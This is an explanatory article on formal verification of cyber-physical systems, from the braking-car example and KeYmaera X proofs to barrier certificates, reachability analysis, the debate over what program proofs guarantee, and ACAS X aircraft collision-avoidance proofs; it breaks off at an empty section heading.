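# Safety proofs about physical systems and the models they depend on

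## What does a safety proof about a physical system say?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include autopilots, warehouse robots, insulin pumps and cars that brake automatically. Engineers call the process under control the plant, which is the aircraft for an autopilot and the car for an emergency braking system. The controller, plant, sensors and actuators (the motors, valves and brakes through which software moves things) continuously affect one another, forming a closed loop.

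Engineers usually gain confidence in such a loop by testing it, but speeds, distances and delays vary continuously, so any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many situations untried. Formal verification tries to do better by proof. Someone describes the system mathematically, states what it must never do, and proves from the description that it never does, in steps small enough for a computer to check. André Platzer, who developed one of the main logics for such proofs, writes in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* (2018) that a proof can cover all of the model's infinitely many behaviours, which finite testing cannot. He adds that the proof applies to the actual system only to the extent that the system fits the model.

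A model is a mathematical description of the control loop and its surroundings. For cyber-physical systems, it is usually a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with a computer's discrete decisions. The specification defines precisely what counts as safe behaviour. A certificate is a mathematical object that shows that the model meets the specification and that a program can check. Examples include a complete formal proof and a barrier certificate, which is a function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones.

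### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. In the model, full braking slows the car at a constant rate b = 8 m/s². From speed v, the car therefore stops in v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, stopping takes 2.5 seconds and 25 m. The controller's only rule is to brake fully before the remaining distance falls below v²/(2b). The specification is that the car never passes the obstacle's position.

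Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out a notation for claims of this kind. A formula of the form P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every possible run of the system α. With s for the position of the car and o for that of the obstacle, the claim about the braking phase reads:

v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(o − s) → [s′ = v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0] s ≤ o

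The part before the arrow says how the car must start, which is not rolling backwards, with working brakes and enough room to stop. The brackets contain the equations of motion and the condition v ≥ 0, which ends the motion once the car is at rest. Without that condition, constant deceleration would send the car into reverse. A run may end at any moment, so the conclusion s ≤ o holds throughout the braking, not just at the end.

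KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can check such a formula. Researchers have used it on ground robots, railways and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The formula must state every condition that the claim depends on. In Platzer's example, a ball dropped from height H should never bounce higher than H. The first version of this claim is false because it doesn't rule out a ball thrown upwards at the start or a gravity constant with the wrong sign. The proof succeeds once the modeller adds the missing conditions.

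Gaps like these come to light because the proof fails, but more dangerous gaps leave the proof intact. Anyone who relies on the 25 m figure assumes that the tyres grip well enough for 8 m/s², that the sensors give the exact distance and speed, that the brakes reach full force at once, and that the obstacle does not move. The formula above remains a theorem even if these assumptions are false. If rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If the brakes respond half a second late on a dry road, the car covers 10 m before it starts to slow and hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s.

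### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the relation between theorem and car an exact form. They work with four ingredients: a real system w, the conditions e it meets in operation, a model m, and the material x that engineers used at design time, such as calibration logs or training data. A configuration u = (w, e, m, x) puts all four together. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of the model and the design material. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real conditions. An assumption, A, is a condition on the whole configuration, and so it is the only one of the three that refers to both sides. The central implication is then:

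(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee and the configuration satisfies the assumption, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. For the braking car, m is the set of equations with the braking rule, and x might be the test log that the figure of 8 m/s² came from. w is one particular car, including the condition of its tyres, and e is the road as it is this morning. Ĝ is the guarantee that the modelled car never passes the obstacle, and G is the guarantee that this car does not hit it.

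A proof checker can settle the first condition by checking the proof line by line, and the result doesn't depend on whether the road is wet. The second condition contains w and e, which are not mathematical objects, so it can only be tested by measurement, such as testing the brakes on real surfaces, comparing sensor readings with a tape measure, and timing the hydraulics with a stopwatch. Li and colleagues require every assumption to be falsifiable, so a measurement can refute it, but no series of measurements can confirm it for every road the car will drive on.

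Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but the implication holds only if the assumptions together are sufficient. An engineer may list grip, sensing, brakes and a stationary obstacle, confirm all four, and still see the car hit the obstacle because the road runs downhill. The engineer could not have learned from the proof that an assumption was missing. An assumption may also be unnecessary for safety on a given day, since a car with 60 m to spare stops in time even on the wet road. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer gives a reason to expect safety, though the car may still avoid the obstacle.

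The assumption that the car can decelerate at 8 m/s² can itself be proved from a model of tyre friction. On a level road, the textbook law of friction puts the greatest possible deceleration at μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The car can therefore decelerate at 8 m/s² whenever μ is at least about 0.82. This proof is valid, but it assumes that the textbook law describes these tyres and that μ is high enough on this road. Deriving μ from the properties of rubber and asphalt would require a third model, with its own assumptions. The chain of proofs eventually has to rest on a measurement. Extending it can still be worthwhile, because a friction coefficient may be easier to measure, or better documented, than the stopping behaviour of one car.

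### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about this gap in public in the 1980s, at first over ordinary programs. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, began with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, not least because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

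Smith thought a proof of the warning program would not have helped. Proof techniques deal with the relation between a program and a model of the world, but he held that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world itself. The specification and the program both describe things in terms of the same model, so a proof that they agree should be called a proof of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". The warning program and its specification could have agreed perfectly even if the designers' model left out the moon. Smith extended the point to simulation, since a simulator is built from the same sort of model and tests only the relation between program and model.

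He also pointed out that a program can meet its specification without doing what was intended. For example, a program that must split a number C into factors A and B can answer 1 and 14 when given 14. The braking car's specification has the same weakness, because a car that never moves also satisfies "never passes the obstacle".

Smith called verification useful and objected mainly to its name. The philosopher James Fetzer went further. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and open to deductive proof, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program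 in any given environment "by means of purely deductive reasoning" (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*).

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he was attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. In a reply published alongside theirs, Fetzer wrote that absolute verification, which is conclusive, does not apply to physical systems, and that the relative verification that does apply to them is not conclusive.

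The two camps were closer in substance than their tone suggests. Hoare had spoken of a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which concedes that it still depends on the hardware. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost word for word Smith's position. Fetzer insisted in a later online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. John McCarthy, a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and program proofs, had used the same phrase against him.

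Lawrence Paulson co-signed another critical letter in 1989. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he holds that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks proof makes testing superfluous. McCarthy came close to this view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), which gave the goal of the field as eliminating the testing of programs on cases, but also listed ways in which machines, manuals and compilers can still cause a verified program to fail. Current practice is consistent with Paulson's view. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, the timing, and whether the interface is the one people wanted.

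McCarthy's paper also contains the distinction that applies best to physical systems. He imagined a program that directs landings at an airport. One specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, for instance that it clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway, and one can verify this from the program text. The other specification is that the aircraft land safely, which depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any aircraft outside the system. As in the friction argument, McCarthy held that this second claim is provable too, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

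The qualifications are easily lost in practice, as they were with Viper, a British microprocessor for safety-critical uses that its suppliers marketed as verified. Avra Cohn, who carried out the proofs, reported in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that they related abstract models of the chip to one another, that the most detailed of the planned proofs was unfinished, and that the top-level specification did not cover resets or time-outs. She also found errors in two of the models that the manufactured chips did not seem to share. A mismatch can therefore be harmless, when the model is faulty but the device is sound. Cohn observed that the formal theorem states its assumptions in full, but that they get lost in informal summaries such as advertising.

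Chips are easier to model than most physical systems. Jon Barwise, a logician who tried to mediate in the debate over program verification, judged in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that mathematical models of computers are in better shape than most models in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand them. He used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models, and noted that there is usually no way to prove that the two fit. He thought a computer's surroundings and users were far harder to model than the machine itself, and in a cyber-physical system the surroundings are part of the feedback loop.

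### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to see what researchers put into the assumption A. They covered 43 papers on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checks and fallbacks during operation), and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume", and discarded anything unfalsifiable, such as the assumption that the environment behaves reasonably. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, assigning 637 in total.

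| Kind of assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling (form of the model, its validity, properties of neural networks) | 53.8% |
| External constraints (environment, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators) | 19.0% |
| Physical (dynamics, actuators, starting state, timing) | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation (sensing and perception) | 8.5% |

The most common assumption tag, at 35.5%, covers the mathematical form of the model, for example that its equations are smooth. Assumptions that the model accurately represents the physical system over the stated range of operation make up 14.3%. Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags.

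Nobody knows what the right share would be, so 8.5% can't be called too low in itself. It is more informative to compare guarantees. Perception assumptions (for example, that a camera system detects the obstacle) make up a smaller part of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or feasibility, although a missed obstacle is first of all a safety problem. Li and colleagues infer that many authors rely on good sensing without writing it down. They acknowledge that the tag for the form of the model may include assumptions that belonged elsewhere, and that their choice of papers probably favours modelling over perception. Page limits may also explain some of the omissions. The figures describe what authors write in papers, and engineers who deploy such systems may well keep fuller lists.

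Even so, an assumption about perception is probably the worst kind to leave unstated. The controller acts on the measured distance to the obstacle, not the true distance, so a measurement error misdirects the rest of the loop even when every other part does what its proof requires. The harm can also be greater. With half the grip, the car still slows from 20 m/s to 14 before impact. If the camera system misses the obstacle altogether, the car hits it at the full 20 m/s, even on a dry road with perfect brakes.

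When a proof states its assumptions, engineers can test them and design for them. Yang and Ozay, in one of the surveyed papers, prove safety on the condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. Engineers can test this condition on the real sensor and monitor it in operation. If the maker of the car's distance sensor guarantees an error of at most 2 metres, the controller can brake 2 metres earlier and the theorem applies again. Without a stated bound, engineers don't know how much earlier the car should brake, or what to measure to find out.

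## How is such a proof made?

The formula for the braking car covered a single stretch of full braking. A working controller has to decide repeatedly whether to brake, and the car keeps moving between decisions. A full hybrid model of the car includes both the decisions and the motion. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) works through nearly the same car, with a stop sign in place of the obstacle. KeYmaera is the predecessor of the prover KeYmaera X.

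### The car as a hybrid program

Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. In the simplest model, the controller watches d continuously and brakes at the exact moment when d falls to v²/(2b). Quesel and colleagues call such a controller event-triggered. It is easy to prove safe but difficult or impossible to build, because it needs a sensor that never pauses and a reaction without delay. Real controllers are time-triggered: they read the sensors, decide, and then wait for the next reading. If at most ε seconds pass between decisions, and the car can either accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b, the whole system is:

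( (?safe; a := A ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*

The sign ∪ marks a choice between accelerating and braking. The test ?safe allows accelerating only if a condition holds, and the next step is to find that condition. The assignment t := 0 then resets a clock. The braces contain the plant, where distance shrinks at rate v, speed changes at rate a, and the clock runs. The conditions after & keep the car from rolling backwards and end the motion after at most ε seconds. The star repeats everything any number of times.

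The program leaves open which option the controller takes when both are available, so a proof about it holds for every controller that accelerates only when the test permits. Braking has no test, so the controller can always brake. This matters because a failed test removes a run from the model. If a modeller mistakenly put an unsatisfiable test such as a² < 0 in front of every option, no runs would get past the controller, and a safety claim about what follows would hold only because there were no runs left to violate it.

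The conditions on the motion can cause the same trouble. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. If the modeller writes "speed at most the set speed" into the plant, the safety proof succeeds even for a faulty controller that always accelerates, because the model contains no motion above the set speed. The remedy is to allow higher speeds in the model and then prove that the controller prevents them.

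### The invariant and the acceleration rule

The loop can repeat any number of times, so the proof works by induction. It needs an invariant J with three properties: J holds at the start, if J holds before a pass through the loop then it holds afterward, and J implies that the car has not passed the obstacle.

The obvious candidate is d ≥ 0, but one pass through the loop does not preserve it. A car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0 and crashes even under full braking. Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in their *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, show how the failed attempt leads to a better candidate. With d ≥ 0 as the invariant, the braking case comes down to one unproved inequality, v² ≤ 2bd. Taking this inequality as the invariant gives:

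d ≥ v²/(2b)

The condition means that the car still has room to stop, and braking preserves it. After t seconds of braking, the speed is v − bt and the distance is d − vt + bt²/2. The car then needs a distance of (v − bt)²/(2b) to stop, which equals v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2. The terms −vt and bt²/2 appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the inequality that held at the start.

Accelerating uses up room, so the controller has to check in advance that enough will remain. In the worst case, the car accelerates for the full ε seconds before the controller can act again. It covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε, from which it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the condition for the test:

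d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The car from before has v = 20 m/s and b = 8 m/s². Suppose also that A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. If the car accelerates for one cycle, it covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s, and then needs 25.5 m to stop. It may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least about 27.5 m away, although it could stop within 25 m if it braked at once. This 2.5 m difference grows with speed, to about 5 m at 40 m/s. Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed safety margin is therefore large enough for every case the formula covers.

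If the modeller leaves the test out, KeYmaera can produce a counterexample. Quesel and colleagues report one in which the car starts 23 units before the stop sign at speed 986, accelerates at rate 38 for 0.1 time units and ends up almost 76 units past the sign. That speed is unrealistic for a car, but the formula doesn't exclude it.

### From the argument to a checked proof

The bracket formulas belong to differential dynamic logic, whose rules reduce a claim about a program to claims about the program's parts:

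| Part of the program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Choice | [α ∪ β]P holds exactly when [α]P and [β]P both hold |
| Sequence | [α; β]P holds exactly when [α][β]P holds |
| Test | [?Q]P holds exactly when Q implies P |
| Assignment | [x := e]P(x) holds exactly when P(e) holds |
| Loop | Prove the three properties of an invariant |
| Differential equation | Insert the solution, or compare derivatives |

For the car, the loop rule produces the three obligations, and the choice rule splits the middle one into a braking case and an accelerating case. Once the rules have removed every bracket, they leave a formula about real numbers with addition and multiplication. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide all such formulas. Any such algorithm needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, and Tarski's original method needs far more, so every additional variable in the model can greatly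 increase the computing time.

The differential equation is the part of the proof that describes the plant. The car's equations have simple solutions, which the prover can insert as in the calculation above. Most realistic equations don't, but the prover can then use a differential invariant, which requires only derivatives. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the rule for inequalities, which says that a quantity that starts at or above zero stays there if its derivative is never negative. For the car, this quantity is 2bd − v². During braking its derivative is 2b(−v) − 2v(−b) = 0, so it does not change. Both methods take v′ = −b from the model, and no later step of the proof checks it. However, engineers can use such a proof to derive a program that compares the model with measurements during operation.

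KeYmaera X keeps its trusted code small. Fulton and colleagues put its core at 1,652 lines, compared with roughly 66,000 for KeYmaera, and note that all such figures are developers' own estimates. Everything else, including the search for proofs, runs outside the core. A mistake there can make a proof attempt fail, but it cannot make the core accept a false theorem. Arithmetic is a partial exception. Platzer explains that KeYmaera X passes the final formulas to Mathematica or Z3, two large external programs. Users don't have to trust these programs if the prover checks a polynomial witness for the answer, but in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity.

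Even modest models lead to long proofs. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the proof of one invariant for a car's motion took 15,378 steps in the core and about 21 seconds of computer time, half of it for arithmetic.

People still have to supply much of the insight, especially the invariant. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) is about a controller for self-driving cars. KeYmaera X could check most parts of the invariant automatically once the researchers had split the problem into enough cases. Two parts also needed separate treatment for positive and negative acceleration, followed by algebra. The researchers had to redo older proofs from scratch because the current version of KeYmaera X no longer had some commands those proofs used.

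In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) reduce this work by carrying a proof over from one model to another. Their example is again a car that must stop in time. They start from the event-triggered model, which is easier to prove safe, and turn it into the time-triggered one in four steps. Two of the steps need facts about this particular car, namely that the stricter test implies the original one and that a car that passes the stricter test stays within bounds until the next decision. With the same approach, they cut the manual part of a proof about an aircraft collision avoidance system from more than 200 commands to 16.

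### Barrier certificates

The derivative argument also works without a special logic. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe barrier certificates as functions that separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. For a model x′ = f(x), a function B of the state x is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

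- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B does not increase along the model's motion, which means that ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0.

A trajectory that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach a state where B is positive. For the braking car, a suitable function is the distance needed to stop minus the distance available:

B = v²/(2b) − d

If the car starts with room to stop, B is at most zero. If the car has passed the obstacle, d is negative and B is positive. Under the modelled braking, the derivative is

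B′ = (v/b)v′ − d′ = (v/b)(−b) + v = 0

so the third condition holds with nothing to spare. The car uses up distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks. If it begins to brake at 20 m/s with 27 m available, B is −2 from start to finish, and the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. The plant equations enter only through f in the third condition. With any braking weaker than b, the derivative is positive and B is no longer a certificate.

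The form of the acceleration rule also follows from B. While the car accelerates, B′ = (A/b + 1)v, so over a full cycle B rises by A/b + 1 times the distance covered. That rise, (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), is the second term of the rule. The controller may accelerate if B will still be at or below zero after the largest rise possible in one cycle.

B rises during acceleration, so it fails the third condition even when the obstacle is a kilometre away. One fix is to replace B with the value it would have at the end of the full cycle. That value stays constant while the car accelerates, the test ensures that it starts at or below zero, and B never exceeds it. For other systems, Samari and colleagues describe relaxed certificates that may rise by a limited amount for up to k − 1 steps, as long as they are no higher after any k consecutive steps than before them.

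To find a certificate for a more complicated system, engineers typically choose a form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients or a neural network, and have a computer search for parameter values that satisfy the conditions. A failed search is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the chosen form may be too simple. Engineers can instead divide the state space into finitely many cells and check how the system can move between them, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and barrier certificates don't need such a grid.

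### Reachable sets

A program can also calculate which states the system can reach, instead of looking for a function that separates safe from unsafe states. Flow* does this for hybrid systems with nonlinear equations. It starts from a set of initial states, such as a range of speeds and distances, and advances in short time steps. For each step it calculates a polynomial and an error interval that together enclose every state the model can occupy during that step. When the controller can switch, Flow* works out which of the enclosed states meet the switching condition and continues from those. If none of the enclosures includes an unsafe state, the model is safe for every initial state in the set.

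Suppose the car is moving at 19 to 20 m/s and is 26 to 28 m from an obstacle when it begins to brake at 8 m/s². One second later, its speed is between 11 and 12 m/s and the obstacle is 10 to 13 m away. When the car stops, between 1 and about 5.4 m remain. This single calculation covers infinitely many starting states and doesn't require anyone to find an invariant.

A Flow* result is narrower than a proof in KeYmaera X, which holds for every positive b, A and ε and for any number of cycles. Flow* works with numerical ranges, up to a fixed time and a fixed number of switches. If each cycle lasts the full 0.1 seconds, ten seconds of driving involve 100 decisions. The enclosures are somewhat larger than the true reachable set so that they include every reachable state. When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, an engineer has to find out whether the model can actually reach that region.

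The calculation uses the plant equations in every time step. If the braking in these equations is stronger than the real braking, each enclosure is slightly wrong, the next one is computed from it, and the final range of stopping positions is farther from the obstacle than it should be.

### Supermartingale certificates

A barrier certificate of this kind must hold on every possible trajectory. If wheels slip at random or gusts push a drone about, some unlucky sequence of events may always lead to failure, and the most one can prove is that failure is improbable. Supermartingale certificates serve this purpose. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give a general form that covers the established variants. Let Xₜ be the state at step t. A certificate is a function f of the state whose values stay within given bounds in given regions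 and which satisfies an expected-decrease condition:

E[f(Xₜ₊₁) | Xₜ] − f(Xₜ) ≤ l(Xₜ)

The left side is the average change of f over the next step, given the current state. The function l sets an upper limit on that change, and the choice of l depends on what one wants to prove. In continuous time, the left side is instead the average rate of change at each instant.

To prove safety, one can choose l = 0 and a function f that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. With l = 0, f does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most f's starting value. If f starts at 0.01, that probability is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

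Proving that a system eventually reaches a goal requires an f that falls by at least some fixed amount per step on average. Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. In each step it either moves 0.01 closer or, with probability 1/4, slips back by 0.01, so its distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average. The distance is therefore a certificate, with l = −0.005, that the robot reaches the target with probability 1.

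This proof depends on the plant through the probabilities. If the robot slips even slightly more often than the model assumes on a slope between distances 3 and 7, the condition is violated, but the robot does not necessarily get stuck. If the probability of slipping rises from 0.25 to at most 0.35, the average progress there is still at least 0.003 per step, and a certificate with l = −0.003 would work. If it rises above one half in part of the slope, the robot moves backward on average in that part. An engineer who relies on such a certificate has to know how the robot moves and how often it slips in every region that the condition covers.

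### What no algorithm can decide

None of these tools can settle every case. Quesel and colleagues note that the verification problem for hybrid systems is not even semi-decidable, so no program can be guaranteed to confirm every safe system, even with unlimited time. This is because a hybrid system can simulate a computer. A continuous variable can store a whole number n as 2⁻ⁿ, and suitable motions and jumps can halve or double the variable to count up or down. Two such counters are enough to run any program. The model reaches its "halt" state exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

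Reachability becomes decidable if the models are restricted so that every continuous variable is a clock that runs at the same rate and can only be reset to zero, but clocks cannot describe a braking car. More general linear equations already make the problem undecidable. Arithmetic is a separate difficulty. Tarski's algorithm handles real arithmetic with addition and multiplication, but adding the sine function, which appears in the equations of almost anything that turns, makes it undecidable. This is because the zeros of the sine can be used to define the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

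Imitating a computer requires perfect precision. The values that stand for 50 and 51 differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵, and no physical quantity is that exact. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) showed that the difficulty disappears if all variables stay within fixed ranges and one accepts answers that are correct up to a small perturbation δ. They also proved that both conditions are necessary. The functions may be any that a computer can approximate to arbitrary precision, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of most differential equations in use.

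Gao, Kong and colleagues applied this result to hybrid systems and built a tool, dReach (*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, 2014). The tool checks a model's behaviour over a limited time and a limited number of switches, and gives one of two answers. "Safe" means that the model cannot reach an unsafe state within those limits. "δ-unsafe" means that it could if the formulas describing it were loosened by δ.

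The car example shows when the algorithm gives each answer. At 20 m/s with full braking, the distance left after t seconds is (d − 25) + (2t − 5)², where d is the distance at the start. This distance is smallest at t = 2.5, when it equals d − 25. Let δ be 0.01 m. If d is 26 m, the car stops a metre short of the obstacle, and the algorithm must answer "safe". If d is 24 m, the car hits the obstacle before it can stop, and the algorithm must answer "δ-unsafe". If d is exactly 25 m, the car stops just touching the obstacle. The exact model is safe, but the slightest loosening makes it unsafe, so both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either.

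Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe design as unsafe, because real machines always meet small disturbances. This is reasonable, but a "safe" result applies only to the exact model. As the 25 m case shows, a design with that result may not tolerate a disturbance of size δ.

In this method, the formula includes the plant equations, which link the state at the start of each stretch of motion to the state at its end. In the bouncing ball example, the final height and speed may differ from the calculated values by up to δ. Such a tolerance is small compared with ordinary modelling errors. For the car at 20 m/s, an extra centimetre of stopping distance corresponds to braking at 7.997 m/s² instead of 8.

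## What has been proved about aircraft collision avoidance, and under which assumptions?

Unlike the braking car, which had a stationary obstacle in front of it, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft, and a pilot carries out the software's instructions. In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop an onboard system for cases in which controllers and crews have both missed a conflict. This system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tracks nearby aircraft and issues resolution advisories, which are spoken and displayed instructions such as "climb".

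ACAS X is the successor to TCAS. RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published its standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018 and its standard for ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, in 2020. A standard for small drones followed in 2022. Airliners still usually carry TCAS II, the current generation of TCAS.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examines a development version of ACAS X for large aircraft. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must therefore stay out of a flat disc extending those distances from the pilot's own aircraft. The system has 16 ordinary advisories, all vertical, including the mild "Do Not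 Climb" and the stronger "Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". It can also issue no instruction, which counts as "Clear of Conflict".

ACAS X chooses its advisories using a lookup table. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to every advisory, because needless alerts distract pilots. A computer calculated the expected score of each action at each point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points and selects the action with the highest score, subject to some additional rules. Because the table balances safety against needless alerts and is calculated for average outcomes in an approximate model, its construction does not by itself guarantee that a particular advisory will prevent a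 collision.

### Safe regions

The table divides a five-dimensional space of situations into 29,212,664 interpolation regions, far too many to write into a hybrid program, so Jeannin and colleagues left the table out of the proof. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. They proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X, then checked whether the table issues each advisory only inside its region.

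Prebet and Platzer give the theorem in outline, with L for the condition that an advisory is safe in the current situation:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

In each pass through the loop, the system either keeps its current advisory or selects a new one that passes the test L, which has the same role as the car's acceleration test. The pilot then chooses a vertical acceleration, and both aircraft move. The theorem is that if L and a few simple conditions (init) hold at the start, no near collision (nocol) ever happens. It covers infinitely many flight paths, because the pilot may comply in any way that meets the advisory's minimum.

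To find L for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues considered the laziest pilot who still complies. This pilot accelerates upward at the minimum rate a until the climb rate rises from v to the required u, and then holds it. The height gained after t seconds is

- vt + at²/2 while the aircraft is still accelerating,
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

Every other compliant pilot flies at least this high, so the intruder is safe if, at every moment, it is either outside the disc's horizontal radius or below the disc that travels along this lowest path.

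The distance at which an advisory is safe depends heavily on how the pilot is assumed to behave in the first few seconds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 ft/s, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). If its pilot responds immediately, accelerating upward at a quarter of gravitational acceleration g, gaining the necessary 100 ft takes about 5.6 seconds, and the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 4,900 ft away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, that distance grows to about 8,900 ft. If the pilot might instead accelerate downward at g/2 during those 5 seconds, it grows to about 36,000 ft, seven times the distance for an immediate response, because the aircraft must first recover from a steep descent.

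The theorems treat the quantities as symbols, so they hold for any values. The assumptions, with the values the ACAS X specification or typical practice supplies, are:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Horizontal motion | The relative velocity of the two aircraft is constant, as when both fly straight at steady speed |
| Intruder's vertical motion | Its climb or descent rate is constant |
| Pilot's response | It begins within 5 seconds, with an acceleration of at least g/4 (3 seconds and g/3 for a strengthened advisory) |
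| Before the response | The pilot may accelerate up or down, usually by at most g/2 |
| Traffic | There is only one intruder |

The first assumption also simplifies the geometry. If the two straight paths would miss each other horizontally by n ft, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a smaller disc, of radius √(500² − n²) ft. If n exceeds 500, no near collision is possible. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the flight paths makes the proof possible but weakens the guarantee.

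The condition "at every moment" is convenient for a proof but slow to check billions of times. The researchers therefore also derived a list of plain inequalities by following the corners and the lower edge of the disc along the path, and proved that the list is equivalent to the original condition. A general algorithm could derive such a list in theory, but would take too long for a problem of this size. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, later automated the derivation for shapes that move in a plane. Their method has to treat turning points separately, because when a descending rectangle starts to climb, its lower edge sweeps through a small notch that the paths of its corners miss, and a test that used only the corners would fail to detect an obstacle there.

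When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the ACAS X engineers, the engineers objected that the condition was too strict, because the system deliberately starts with a mild advisory early in an encounter and strengthens it only if necessary. The researchers responded with a weaker condition, which requires an advisory to be "safeable", meaning that it is safe or that later advisories can still make it safe. To check this, they calculate the lowest and the highest path the aircraft could take under the first advisory. They then test the strongest available climb from the lowest path and the strongest available descent from the highest. At least one of the two must avoid the intruder.

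The theorem for safeable advisories has two gaps that the simpler theorems do not. In its model, the pilot responds immediately, whereas an earlier theorem in the same paper allows for a delay. The researchers also had not yet proved that the system always finds another safeable advisory when the first one expires. If none existed, the theorem would be vacuously true from that point on, as with the unsatisfiable test in the car's controller.

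### What the comparison with the table found

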